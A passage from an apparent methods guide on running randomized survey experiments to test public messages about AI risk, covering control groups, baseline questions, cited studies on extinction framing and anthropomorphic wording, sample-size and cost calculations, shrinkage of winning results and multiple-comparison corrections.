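Noah Wilson skipped the first question in the pilot he describes in *Effective AI Outreach*. He randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four texts: a summary of expert concern, an explanation of how AI pursues goals too literally, an analogy about a child who has to hire adults to run a company, or a story about gradually losing control of AI. He then asked how the reading had affected their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation. Of the participants, 79% said they were more concerned and 81% more supportive. Wilson called it a definitive finding that short texts can influence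 people's concern.

The answer options were weighted toward more concern. Readers could choose "less concerned", "no change", or slightly, moderately or much "more concerned", so someone answering at random would report more concern 60% of the time. Wilson scored the options from −1 to 3, with 0 meaning no change, so random answers would average 1.0. His readers averaged 1.50 for concern and 1.70 for regulation. Twenty of them were friends and relatives, whom he thanks for tolerating months of conversation about AI risk.

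The main problem is that people are bad at reporting how their opinions have changed, which a balanced scale would not have solved. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, told people about a Republican state legislator whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Among Democrats, 87% said the accusation made them less likely to support him. But Democrats' support was practically the same in a random group who had read about the accusation as in a group who had not, presumably because few would have backed him anyway. Most Republicans said the accusation made no difference, but Republicans who had read about it supported him two points less on a seven-point scale than those who had not.

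Graham and Coppock argue that when people are asked how their views have changed, they express what they think now. Someone who was already worried about AI may tick "much more concerned" to mean "very concerned". In 12 of 20 comparisons, the self-reports pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment (the paper's later *Errata* confirm this count). Asking people for their opinion, and then for the opinion they would have had without the information, gave the wrong direction in only three of 20. This method could help a campaign study an event most people have already heard about, when it is too late to form a control group.

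Wilson's pilot can still compare the four texts with one another, because he assigned them at random. Even if readers reported their current level of concern, a text that left people more concerned would tend to score higher. The story about gradual loss of control scored highest, at 1.88, and the explanation of literal goals scored lowest, at 1.24. With 25 readers per text, differences this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time if all four texts worked equally well. Wilson reports this and presents the story's lead as tentative. But comparing the four texts with one another cannot show that any of them raised concern.

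### What the control group should see

The right control depends on the decision the campaign has to make.

| The control arm sees | The difference estimates | A remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No message | The effect of sending the message instead of staying silent | Any text about AI might have had the same effect |
| A placebo about another subject, such as skiing | The effect of the message beyond that of reading something | Only the message arm has been thinking about AI |
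| A placebo about a harmless use of AI, such as music | The effect of the warning beyond that of thinking about AI | The placebo may itself reassure or alarm people |
| The campaign's current message | The gain from switching to the new one | Both messages may be useless |

When a campaign is deciding whether to pay for a mailing, the natural control is a group that gets no message, because people who aren't sent the leaflet won't be sent an unrelated one instead. A placebo is better for finding out why a message works. AI Impacts chose its placebo well in one respect, because it presented the music text as a warning too and so gave both arms the same hint about the survey's purpose. A group that already has a decent leaflet should use it as the control when testing a new one, and add a small arm with no message if it has never tested the old leaflet.

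Some researchers use "control" to mean an opposing message, so readers should check what the word means in each experiment. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) repeated an experiment on genetically modified food. The treatment text said that genetically modified crops prevent blindness, and the control text said that their health effects were uncertain. Support differed by 14 to 18 points out of 100 between the two groups. The favourable text may have raised support, the unfavourable text may have lowered it, or both may have happened. Comparing a warning about AI with an optimistic text would create the same ambiguity.

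### Does the first question spoil the second?

With a proper control group, a tester can skip asking people's views before the message and just compare the groups afterwards. Asking beforehand makes the estimate more precise, but researchers long avoided it because they feared it would reveal the study's purpose or make people stick to their first answer. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the two approaches in six studies and found that they tended to give the same results.

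Jordan and colleagues tested whether asking people a question beforehand, as well as afterwards, changes the measured effects. They ran six experiments in each of three samples, with 13,163 Americans in total, and randomly decided which experiments would include the earlier question. Including it shrank the measured effects by about 20% on average. In one sample, telling people that foreign aid is about 1% of the federal budget raised support for it by 8.9 points when they answered only afterwards, and by 6.5 points when they also answered beforehand.

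People who remember their first answer may want to seem consistent. In three of the experiments, 30% of those who answered twice changed their answer, and half of these believed they had not. The shrinkage was concentrated among people who judged correctly whether they had changed. Jordan and colleagues warn that this is only suggestive, because the message affected how well people judged. Putting more unrelated questions between the two answers did not help.

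In most tests of AI risk messages, it is worth asking people's views before they see a message, even though wanting to stay consistent with their first answer may make them report less change afterwards. A message that raises support by five points may appear to raise it by four, but if the measured effects of all the messages shrink by the same amount, the most effective message will still rank first. The same desire for consistency may have reduced the rises measured in the Harvard and Georgiadis studies, which is one reason not to assume that before-and-after studies always exaggerate a message's effect.

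Showing everyone both the message and the placebo can understate the message's effect. A tester with a small budget might do this, with half the sample seeing the message first and half the placebo, and ask a question after each text. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) sets out when this design works. Suppose a message raises support for regulation by four points and people keep their new opinion. After the first text, the group that has read the message is four points ahead. After the second, both groups have read it and are level. The average of the two differences is two points, half the true effect.

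Liu and Zhang recommend showing each person both texts, with the order varied between people, when researchers can argue that the effect carried over from the first text is equal in both orders. They also show that a statistical check for unequal carryover often misses it. A warning that AI could kill everyone is likely to stay with people longer than a text about music, so in a test of such a warning, each person should see only one of the two.

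## What to vary between messages: the randomized experiments on AI risk

Once a campaign has chosen an outcome and a control group, it has to decide how its messages should differ. It can compare whole messages, such as two finished leaflets, to find the better one. Or it can change a single feature of one text, such as the speaker, to help explain why a message works. Researchers have used both designs in randomized experiments on messages about AI, with more than 20,000 participants in total.

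### Whole messages and single features

Suppose a campaign has two leaflets. One warns in 600 words that AI could escape human control, with a picture of a robot and a quotation from a professor. The other warns in 200 words about job losses, with a photograph of a cashier. The campaign randomly assigns people to read one or the other, and the jobs leaflet produces more support for regulation.

If the campaign only wants to know which leaflet to print, this test is enough. But the campaign can't conclude that people care more about jobs than about losing control of AI, because the shorter text or the photograph may have caused the difference. To learn whether quoting the professor helped, it would have to test the first leaflet with and without the quotation.

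Single-feature tests have drawbacks too. Changing one sentence usually has a smaller effect than using a whole new leaflet, so testers need more people to detect it. It is also hard to change only one thing. Replacing "thousands of patients" with "Maria, a nurse from Leeds" makes the text more vivid, but it also makes the harm described smaller. Testers can measure the overall effect of the edit, but they can't tell which of these changes caused it.

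### Why one message can't represent a category

Campaigners often want to know how well a whole category of messages works, such as messages about extinction. The ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues used three messages per theme, which left the themes' averages uncertain however many people took part. A test with one message per category is even less reliable. Suppose extinction messages and jobs messages raise support for regulation equally on average, but the effects of individual messages in each category vary with a standard deviation of three percentage points. A researcher who tests one message from each category will find a gap of at least four points about one time in three, even if she measures both effects perfectly.

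Several messages per category reduce this error. If *n* people read *k* messages from a category, the standard error of the category's average is

√(*s*²/*k* + *p*²/*n*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the messages' effects and *p* is the standard deviation of people's answers. Take *s* as 3 points, *p* as 50 points (typical of a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly) and *n* as 1,000. If all 1,000 people read the same message, the standard error is 3.4 points. If they are spread over ten messages, with 100 readers each, it falls to 1.8 points without a single extra participant.

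A British experiment on protest coverage took the idea much further. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes how researchers collected every mainstream news article about disruptive environmental protests over two years and drew 100 at random, with widely read articles more likely to be chosen. About 26 people read each article, 2,573 in all, and another 649 read none. A percentage from a group of 26 is typically off by about ten points, so the results for any single article are almost uninformative. Together, however, the 100 groups gave a good estimate of the effects of such coverage. One clear effect was that the environment became a more prominent issue for readers.

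Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 interventions on 7,624 people, with several interventions for each of three themes. They found that interventions emphasising social relevance did most to motivate people to share news articles. An AI campaign could similarly test, say, six messages about extinction and six about jobs.

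### Crossing two features

A tester can also vary two features at once and test every combination. Suppose a campaign writes four versions of a letter, and 250 people read each version. The table gives invented percentages of readers who then support regulation.

| | Letter about jobs | Letter about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by a computer scientist | 56% | 58% |
| Signed by a local pastor | 60% | 50% |

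The jobs letters average 58% and the extinction letters 54%. The scientist's letters average 57% and the pastor's 55%. All 1,000 readers contribute to both comparisons.

Crossing also shows whether the best subject depends on who signs. Here, the extinction letter does two points better than the jobs letter when the scientist signs them, but ten points worse when the pastor does. If these differences are real, testing only the scientist's letters would have led the campaign to give the pastor the less effective one.

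### One victim or many

Many people believe that the public will spend more to save identified victims than to save an equal number of statistical ones. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) noted that nobody had yet tested the possible causes of this difference. The forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an honours thesis in which Tabi Ward applied the idea to AI.

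Ward's team wrote short stories about several dangers, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The team drafted the stories with ChatGPT and edited them for consistency. 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

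Concern was 0.06 higher after the stories about individuals than after the statistical ones. The team reported a standard error of 0.03 and a p-value of 0.016, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 1.6% of the time. Allowing for rounding, the 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.11.

The post gives no units for the difference, but it is small in any plausible unit. On a five-point scale, it would equal one reader in 17 moving up one extra step. In standard deviations, it would put the typical reader of an individual's story ahead of about 52% of the people who read statistics, where 50% would mean no difference. The post advises campaigners to use vivid stories, ideally with identifiable victims. That is reasonable if using a story requires no trade-off, but the advantage is too small to justify choosing a weaker argument because it includes a victim.

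The team also asked why the stories about individuals did better. It split the difference in concern into a part that ran through how vivid readers found the story, a part that ran through how controllable the danger seemed, and a remainder:

0.06 ≈ 0.04 (vividness) + 0.00 (control) + 0.02 (remainder).

The post concludes that vividness fully explains the effect. This goes too far, because the team randomized the victims but not the vividness. People who were already alarmed may have called their story vivid for that reason. The remainder also has a standard error of 0.03, so it could be as large as the whole effect. (A caption in the post states that readers found the individual stories *less* vivid. The text and the statistics point the other way, so the caption is probably a mistake.)

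Testing several dangers is a strength, because the result doesn't depend on one well-written story. The most compelling story concerned a single victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, and it was the only one about a hypothetical future. That is encouraging for people who warn of disasters that haven't happened yet. The post then recommends images of AI systems earning money and multiplying into the billions, rather than a puzzle about asking an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell. Neither passage has a victim, so the experiment can't be used to choose between them.

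### Human-like language and the "Doomsday" packet

Critics of AI coverage complain that writers describe AI systems as if they were people, for example by calling a chatbot's false statement a "hallucination". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes opinions. Between January and May 2026, they paid Americans $16.50 each to read a packet of seven or eight pages and answer questions before and after. The packets described either large language models, the systems behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, which choose what people see online. There was a human-like and a plain version for each topic. For example, a passage about what nobody fully understands about the models refers to how they "think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version and to "the mechanisms behind them" in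 the plain one.

Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans could lose control of it, and whether it will replace human workers. They judged the results with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means that the data are five times as likely if the wording has no effect as they are if it has one. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes. It was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers.

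With 366 readers of the human-like versions and 352 of the plain ones, the margin of error was about 0.15 standard deviations for each outcome. The experiment could easily have missed an advantage as small as the one for individual victims. The analysis also excluded people who failed a reading test, including 38 of the 200 who read the plain text about language models and 25 of the 200 who read the human-like version. This difference may have made the two groups slightly less comparable.

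Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) did find an effect of wording. In one of their two experiments in Germany, 862 people read a news-style article about AI that stressed risk or progress and used human-like or machine-like language. Both the emphasis on progress and the machine-like language increased trust in AI. Wording may shift trust in AI as a source of information more easily than it shifts opinions about jobs or human control. Neither experiment suggests that human-like language will do much to help a writer persuade readers of a danger.

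When researchers find no effect, readers may suspect that nothing could have changed people's minds in one sitting. To address this, Hou and colleagues included a "Doomsday" packet, with excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and severe social harms from AI. The 97 people who read it came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37), so a single session can change opinions about AI.

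The evidence was inconclusive on whether the Doomsday readers became more worried about losing control of AI, the outcome closest to existential risk. The fall in their confidence in safety testing is also doubtful, because the researchers asked different questions about it before and after the reading. If the second set tended to produce gloomier answers, confidence would appear to fall whatever people had read. The researchers could correct for this by comparing the Doomsday readers' changes with everyone else's. The problem doesn't affect the comparison of wordings, since everyone answered both sets, or the result on AI's overall impact, which rests on a single question.

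### Content against source

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied both the content of a message and its stated source. They recruited 2,142 Americans through an online platform and randomly assigned them to five arms of roughly 430. Two arms read that AI could reduce energy use in buildings, and two read that AI in every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland. Each text was attributed to scientific research in one arm and to a news article in the other. The fifth arm, a control group, read nothing.

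The table shows effects relative to the control group on scales from −100 to 100, with 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 (14.4 to 26.7) | −29.4 (−35.8 to −23.0) |
| AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (−4.5 to 8.1) | −10.5 (−16.9 to −4.1) |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | −4.2 (−9.8 to 1.4) | +5.4 (−0.1 to 11.0) |
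| Will use AI chatbots more | −0.6 (−4.2 to 3.1) | −9.3 (−13.1 to −5.6) |

The negative text changed beliefs about the environment five times as much as it changed support for regulation. Brodeur and colleagues count the increase in support as statistically significant because they had preregistered a one-sided test for an increase. The usual two-sided confidence interval just includes zero.

A paragraph about electricity also made people more pessimistic about what AI will do to humanity. This matters for existential risk because it suggests that a complaint about one harm can affect people's view of the whole technology. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the estimate falls to 7.7 points without adjustment for people's background and prior use of AI.

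The source hardly mattered. The negative text lowered optimism about the environment by 30.4 points when it came from the news and by 28.4 when it came from a scientist. It raised support for regulation by 3.3 points when it came from the news and by 7.6 when it came from a scientist, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only one outcome, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge, differed clearly between sources.

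This was a weak test of the advice to choose the right messenger, because the researchers changed only a few words and a link and named no one readers might admire or distrust. We can't tell from it whether a conservative would rather hear about AI from a pastor than from Sam Altman. We also can't tell whether bad news generally has a stronger effect than good news, because the positive text was about buildings and the negative text was about AI as a whole.

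### News articles about benefits and risks

Researchers who surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024 found a similar gap between belief and policy. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group read nothing else. A second group also read a 426-word mock news article about AI's benefits for health care, work, public safety and education. A third group instead read a 405-word article about AI's dangers in the same areas, such as serious errors and surveillance.

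On a seven-point scale, the article about risks made people's expectations of AI's effects 0.80 points more negative, while the one about benefits made them 0.40 points more positive. The article about risks also lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points, but it raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points (interval about 0.05 to 0.37). The article about benefits didn't reduce support for regulation.

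The researchers may have affected these estimates by ending the survey early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, since the control group had no article to read. The two article arms had 829 and 877 people left, compared with 1,330 in the control group, although the researchers may have assigned more people to the control group from the start. If impatient people have different opinions about AI, removing them from only the article arms made the groups less comparable. Giving the control group a neutral article of similar length would have let the researchers apply the same rule to everyone.

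A 2021 experiment with single-sentence messages found much weaker effects. Among people who read no message, 58% supported the development of AI. Support was 55% among those who read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", and 59% among those who read that it can improve lives. The messages' length may explain the weaker effects, but the experiments also differed in their arguments, questions and dates. Confirming that longer messages work better would require testing the same argument at two lengths.

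### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

The best-known experiments on existential risk messages test some critics' claim that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered studies with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

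Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions, on one of three topics: existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not style. They then asked participants what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows the effects of the existential risk headlines compared with no headlines.

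| Outcome | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harms (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, the six figures in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. In May, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, of which three or four would look significant by chance even if every effect were zero. They therefore adjusted their p-values, and the adjusted value for this result was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

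The effect also did not reappear in the larger June study. The p-value reported there implies an interval of about −0.18 to 0.40, which rules out all but a very small fall. Unlike the May study, the June study had no British participants and asked people to rate every harm instead of one of each kind. The evidence against distraction is good for Americans, but the June study could not have detected an effect confined to Britain.

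This result is evidence only about individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as human, points out that it does not show what happens to research funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a minister who can introduce only one bill may have to choose between subjects even if voters can worry about both.

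The first row of the table is the most useful for campaigners. Five headlines about existential risk raised participants' belief that AI can cause such harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and a second sample confirmed the result. Participants still thought existential harms less likely than immediate ones. The researchers also recorded whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development. The article concentrates on the ratings, but the data are public, so a campaign could check whether the headlines led people to sign.

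### Extinction against other harms

Social Change Lab, a research group, set out to study action rather than belief. Its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised to identify at least three to five concerns and framings that make people more willing to mobilise. In March 2026, the group ran a preregistered randomized trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, gives the scores on an index of willingness to act:

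| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environment | 100 |
| Jobs | 58 |
| Relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The low score for extinction is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines raise belief, since belief need not lead to action. But the scores are hard to translate into a practical difference. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers scaled the index to the highest-scoring harm. If so, the environment and extinction would score 100 and 14 whether they raised the share of people willing to act by 50 and 7 points or by 5 and 0.7. The post also reports no uncertainty intervals. It says that more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, and breaking down those signatures by harm would largely settle how big the practical difference is.

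Rankings also depend on which themes a study includes. The environment ranked first in Britain, but it was not among the six themes that Trippenbach and colleagues tested in the United States, where jobs ranked first. Children did well as a theme in the American study, but the British trial didn't cover children's use of AI companions, according to the post. A campaigner choosing between child safety and extinction therefore still has no randomized comparison of how far each moves people to act.

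The post cites recent protests as support for the ranking. About 300 people joined PauseAI's largest march against extinction risk, in London in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. But marching takes much longer than signing a petition, and the data centre could affect the signatories' own town. The post also reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. As with vividness in Ward's experiment, the people who felt angry may already have been more willing to act before they read anything, so this is weak evidence that a campaign should try to make people angry.

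### Common advice without a direct test

No published experiment on AI risk appears to have isolated the effect of a trusted messenger, an analogy for AI, or an endorsement from concerned experts, though campaigners often hear that they should use these. AI Impacts and Noah Wilson tested texts that relied on expert opinion or an analogy, but they compared whole texts with few readers each, so they could not separate the effect of the experts or the analogy from that of everything else in the text. To test an endorsement, a researcher would show everyone the same argument and add the experts' names for a random half.

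The Center for AI Safety's statement places extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the effect of that comparison is also untested. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, either because people care strongly about the other threats or because they find the comparison implausible, though its data don't clearly show this happening. Showing half of a sample the statement without the comparison would be one of the cheapest tests a campaign could run.

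| What differed between the arms | What moved | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Individual victims or statistics | Concern was 0.06 higher with individual victims | *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* |
| Human-like or plain wording | No clear effect on 13 outcomes | Hou and colleagues |
| Human-like or machine-like wording | Trust in AI was higher with machine-like wording | Bilandzic and Bürger |
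| Scientist or news article as the source | Almost nothing | Brodeur and colleagues |
| Text on AI's energy use or no text | Environmental optimism fell by 29 points out of 200; support for regulation rose by about 5 | Brodeur and colleagues |
| Article on AI's risks or a definition only | Expectations worsened by 0.80 on a seven-point scale; support for regulation rose by 0.21 | Experiment of May 2024 |
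| Existential risk headlines or none | Belief that AI can cause existential harm rose by about 0.25 on a five-point scale; no consistent fall in concern about present harms | Hoes and Gilardi |
| Environment, jobs, relationships or extinction | Willingness to act was highest for the environment and lowest for extinction | *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* |
| A named messenger the audience trusts | No direct test found | |
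| The same argument with or without an analogy | No direct test found | |
| The same argument with or without expert endorsement | No direct test found | |
| With or without a comparison to pandemics and nuclear war | No direct test found | |

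## How many people a test needs, and how to read the winner

Before running one of the missing tests in that table, a campaign has to decide how many people to recruit. The number depends mostly on how large a difference the campaign expects between messages, and competent messages usually differ very little in effect.

### How much political advertisements differ

The best evidence comes from election campaigns. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments that 51 Democratic and left-leaning campaigns ran through the testing company Swayable. The campaigns tested 617 video advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Each experiment randomly assigned people to watch an advertisement or a placebo, such as a public service video about texting while driving, then asked how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The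 researchers had Swayable's complete archive, so campaigns could not withhold unsuccessful tests.

| Elections | Average effect of an advertisement | Standard deviation of true effects | Average gap between two random advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.5 points | 1.7 points |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 points | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

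The standard deviations describe how much the advertisements' true effects differed. The measured effects varied far more because only a few hundred people saw a typical advertisement, so Hewitt and colleagues estimated the variation due to chance and removed it. The gaps in the last column follow from the standard deviations if the true effects have a bell-shaped distribution.

These are small numbers, but they matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people. The standard deviation across advertisements was about half the average effect, so an advertisement one standard deviation above average persuades about 50% more people than an average one. In a simulation of a Senate campaign with $5 million to spend, testing added about 15,000 votes to the 25,000 that untested advertising would have won. The simulation assumes that advertisements that do better in surveys also do proportionally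 better on air.

Common theories of persuasion were little help in predicting which advertisements would work. Research assistants recorded features such as an advertisement's tone, its speaker and the emotions it appealed to. Of 39 checks on whether a feature predicted success, only one found a consistent, statistically significant relationship across elections. "Pushy" advertisements improved people's opinion of the candidate, but did not reliably increase their intention to vote for that candidate. Features that predicted success in 2018 often failed to do so in 2020, so an AI campaign should be wary of relying on rules derived from earlier tests.

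*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential election. The average effect on voting intentions was 0.7 points. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people in closely contested states and elsewhere. Campaigners sometimes explain a small average effect by assuming that the message works very well on some people and badly on others, but the study found little sign of that. The estimates still allow for moderate differences, since the gap between Democrats and Republicans could be anywhere from about −1 to 3 points, a wide range compared with the average effect.

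AI risk messages may have larger effects than these, since the subject is less familiar. But two versions of one argument share most of their content, so their effects probably differ less than those of two unrelated advertisements.

### The orangutan against the chimpanzee

AI Impacts' caption about an orangutan and jemist's version about chimpanzees, which forum readers could not agree on, make a good example. A campaign could randomly assign each participant to read one of the two and then ask whether governments should prohibit AI that is more intelligent than people. Say about half will answer yes. The number of people the campaign needs in each arm is

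n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ².

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question that divides them evenly. δ is the smallest true difference the campaign wants to detect, so five percentage points is 0.05. The 1.96 means that if the two texts are equally persuasive, only 5% of tests will show a statistically significant difference. The 0.84 means that if the true difference is δ, the test has an 80% chance of a significant result, which is called its power. The 2 is there because chance affects the averages of both arms.

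For a difference of five percentage points, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 people per arm. Because the formula divides by δ², halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

The survey platform Prolific recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour and charges non-profits a fee of one third on top (*What is your pricing?*). At $12 an hour, a five-minute survey costs a non-profit about $1.33 per person before tax.

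| Difference to detect | People per arm | Cost of both arms | People per arm with a baseline question | Cost with a baseline question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | $4,200 | 560 | $1,500 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | $26,000 | 3,530 | $9,400 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | $105,000 | 14,100 | $38,000 |

Other panels charge more. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) prices 15,000 interviews on the polling firm Verasight's panel at $65,000 to $70,000, or about $4.50 each. The cheapest test without a baseline question would cost about $14,000 at that price.

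Asking people's opinion before they read anything lets the researcher remove differences that existed already. If the first and second answers have a correlation of *r*, the campaign needs only 1 − *r*² times as many people. A correlation of 0.8, which here means that about 90% of people give the same answer twice, cuts the number to 36% of the original. The real reduction is probably smaller, because the 20% shrinkage that Jordan and colleagues found would raise that figure to 56%.

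If the campaign only wants to know which version people understand better, it needs far fewer people. If 60% of readers could explain one version correctly and 70% could explain the other, about 350 people per version would be enough.

### What a small test can still settle

Suppose the chimpanzee version is truly one point better, but the campaign can afford only 1,570 people per arm. A difference would then have to reach about 3.5 points to be statistically significant. Only about 9% of such tests would produce a significant result. All of those results would exaggerate the size of the true difference at least 3.5 times, and about one in 15 of them would favour the orangutan version.

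The same test is still useful for choosing between versions. If the campaign prints whichever version comes out ahead, it will pick the better one about 71% of the time. The political practitioners studied by Broockman and colleagues did barely better than chance.

So the campaign should read a result according to how it plans to use it. If 52.5% of the chimpanzee readers and 50% of the orangutan readers say yes, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1 to 6 percentage points. That is a good enough reason to print the chimpanzee version, since both cost the same to print, but a bad reason to tell other campaigns that chimpanzees persuade better.

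### Why the best of many messages looks better than it is

Picking the top result from a long list makes the exaggeration worse. Suppose 20 equally persuasive messages each get 2,000 readers. The percentage who say yes to each message has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so by chance alone the top message will, on average, score 2.1 points above the mean of all 20. With 100 messages, the gap is 2.8 points.

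Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each result towards the average of all the messages:

shrunken lead = observed lead × τ² / (τ² + *s*²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the messages' true effects and *s* is the standard error of each result. If τ is 0.5 points, as in the 2020 races below the presidency, and each message has 2,000 readers, the multiplier is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1.25), or one sixth. An observed lead of 3 points over the average message shrinks to 0.5. If τ is 1.5 points, as in 2018, the same lead shrinks only to 1.9, because real differences of that size are then common.

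This calculation assumes that all the messages share one control group. Chance variation in that group raises or lowers every message's estimate equally, so it doesn't affect the lead. If each message had its own control group of 2,000 people, the lead would have twice the random variance and would shrink to about 0.3.

The winner is still the best choice, but the campaign shouldn't promise its donors three extra points. The winner's estimated lead after shrinkage is 0.5 points, which gives it roughly an 86% chance of being better than the average message.

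A tester can estimate τ from the results themselves. If the 20 results have a variance of 1.5 and luck accounts for 1.25 of it, the remaining 0.25 is τ squared, so τ is 0.5. Twenty messages give only a rough estimate, so it helps to also use estimates from similar tests. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for AI risk messages. A group that released a large set of results, including the failures, would make other groups' tests easier to interpret.

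With 40,000 participants and a τ of 0.5, choosing the best draft gains about 0.4 points over an average one, whether the test includes five, ten or 20 drafts. Testing more drafts improves the chance of including a very good one, but leaves fewer readers for each, which makes the good one harder to identify.

### Many comparisons, and claims about subgroups

If AI Impacts' ten arguments were equally persuasive, a tester who compared all 45 pairs would still have a 63% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference.

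The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, so each of the 45 would need a p-value below 0.0011. The Holm method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. Coppock and colleagues used it when checking whether some videos led more people to quit their surveys than others. Three of 29 weekly checks were significant before correction, and none were after it. Chance alone would produce three or more about 18% of the time.

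Corrections for multiple comparisons also make real differences harder to detect, so a campaign is better off choosing a few comparisons beforehand. With four planned comparisons, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125.

Selective publication creates the same problem across a field. Coppock and colleagues imagined that journals had published only the statistically significant results from their experiments on opinions of the candidates. Readers would have seen one large positive effect and three negative ones, and might have built theories about what was special about those weeks. If ten AI safety groups each test a message and only the group with an impressive result writes a blog post, its post will mislead the others.

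Analyzing subgroups adds many comparisons. Testers can also mistake a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another for a difference between the groups. In a test with 1,570 people per arm, half of them women, the chimpanzee version might lead by six points among women and by three among men, and only the women's result would be significant. But the difference between those leads is three points, with an interval from −4 to 10, so the test gives no good reason to send men a different text. To detect a five-point difference between the effects on women and men, the campaign would need about 6,270 people per arm, four times as many as for a five-point effect overall.

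### Plan first, then test again

Testers who choose their comparisons after seeing the results can nearly always find a winner. Preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting the data, lets readers see which comparisons were planned. A plan for the two animals would fit on a page and give the exact texts and question, the number of participants, the rule for excluding careless ones, and any subgroup the campaign intends to examine.

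Researchers can change their plans as long as they disclose the changes. Hewitt and colleagues filed one plan for the 2018 experiments and a second before they analysed those from 2020, and they list where they departed from them. In the second plan, they predicted that features that had seemed to matter in 2018 would matter again in 2020, and they found that many did not.

Campaigns can likewise retest a winning message on new people. Pink and colleagues' appeal to repay health workers beat the plain message in one test but not in the next, which shows why a retest is worth the money. The second estimate needs no correction for the luck that may have helped the message win, because the campaign chose the message before seeing the new answers.

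Detecting a half-point lead in a second test would take about 157,000 people per arm. A more realistic test compares the winner with no message to check that it raises support at all. If the gain is two points, a test with 9,800 people per arm will probably detect it, or 3,530 with a good baseline question.

### Sending more readers to the leaders

Equal arms waste many participants on messages that are clearly failing. An adaptive design shifts new participants towards the messages that are doing well. One simple version drops the worse half after each round:

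| Round | Messages | New readers per message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 500 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2 | 4,000 |

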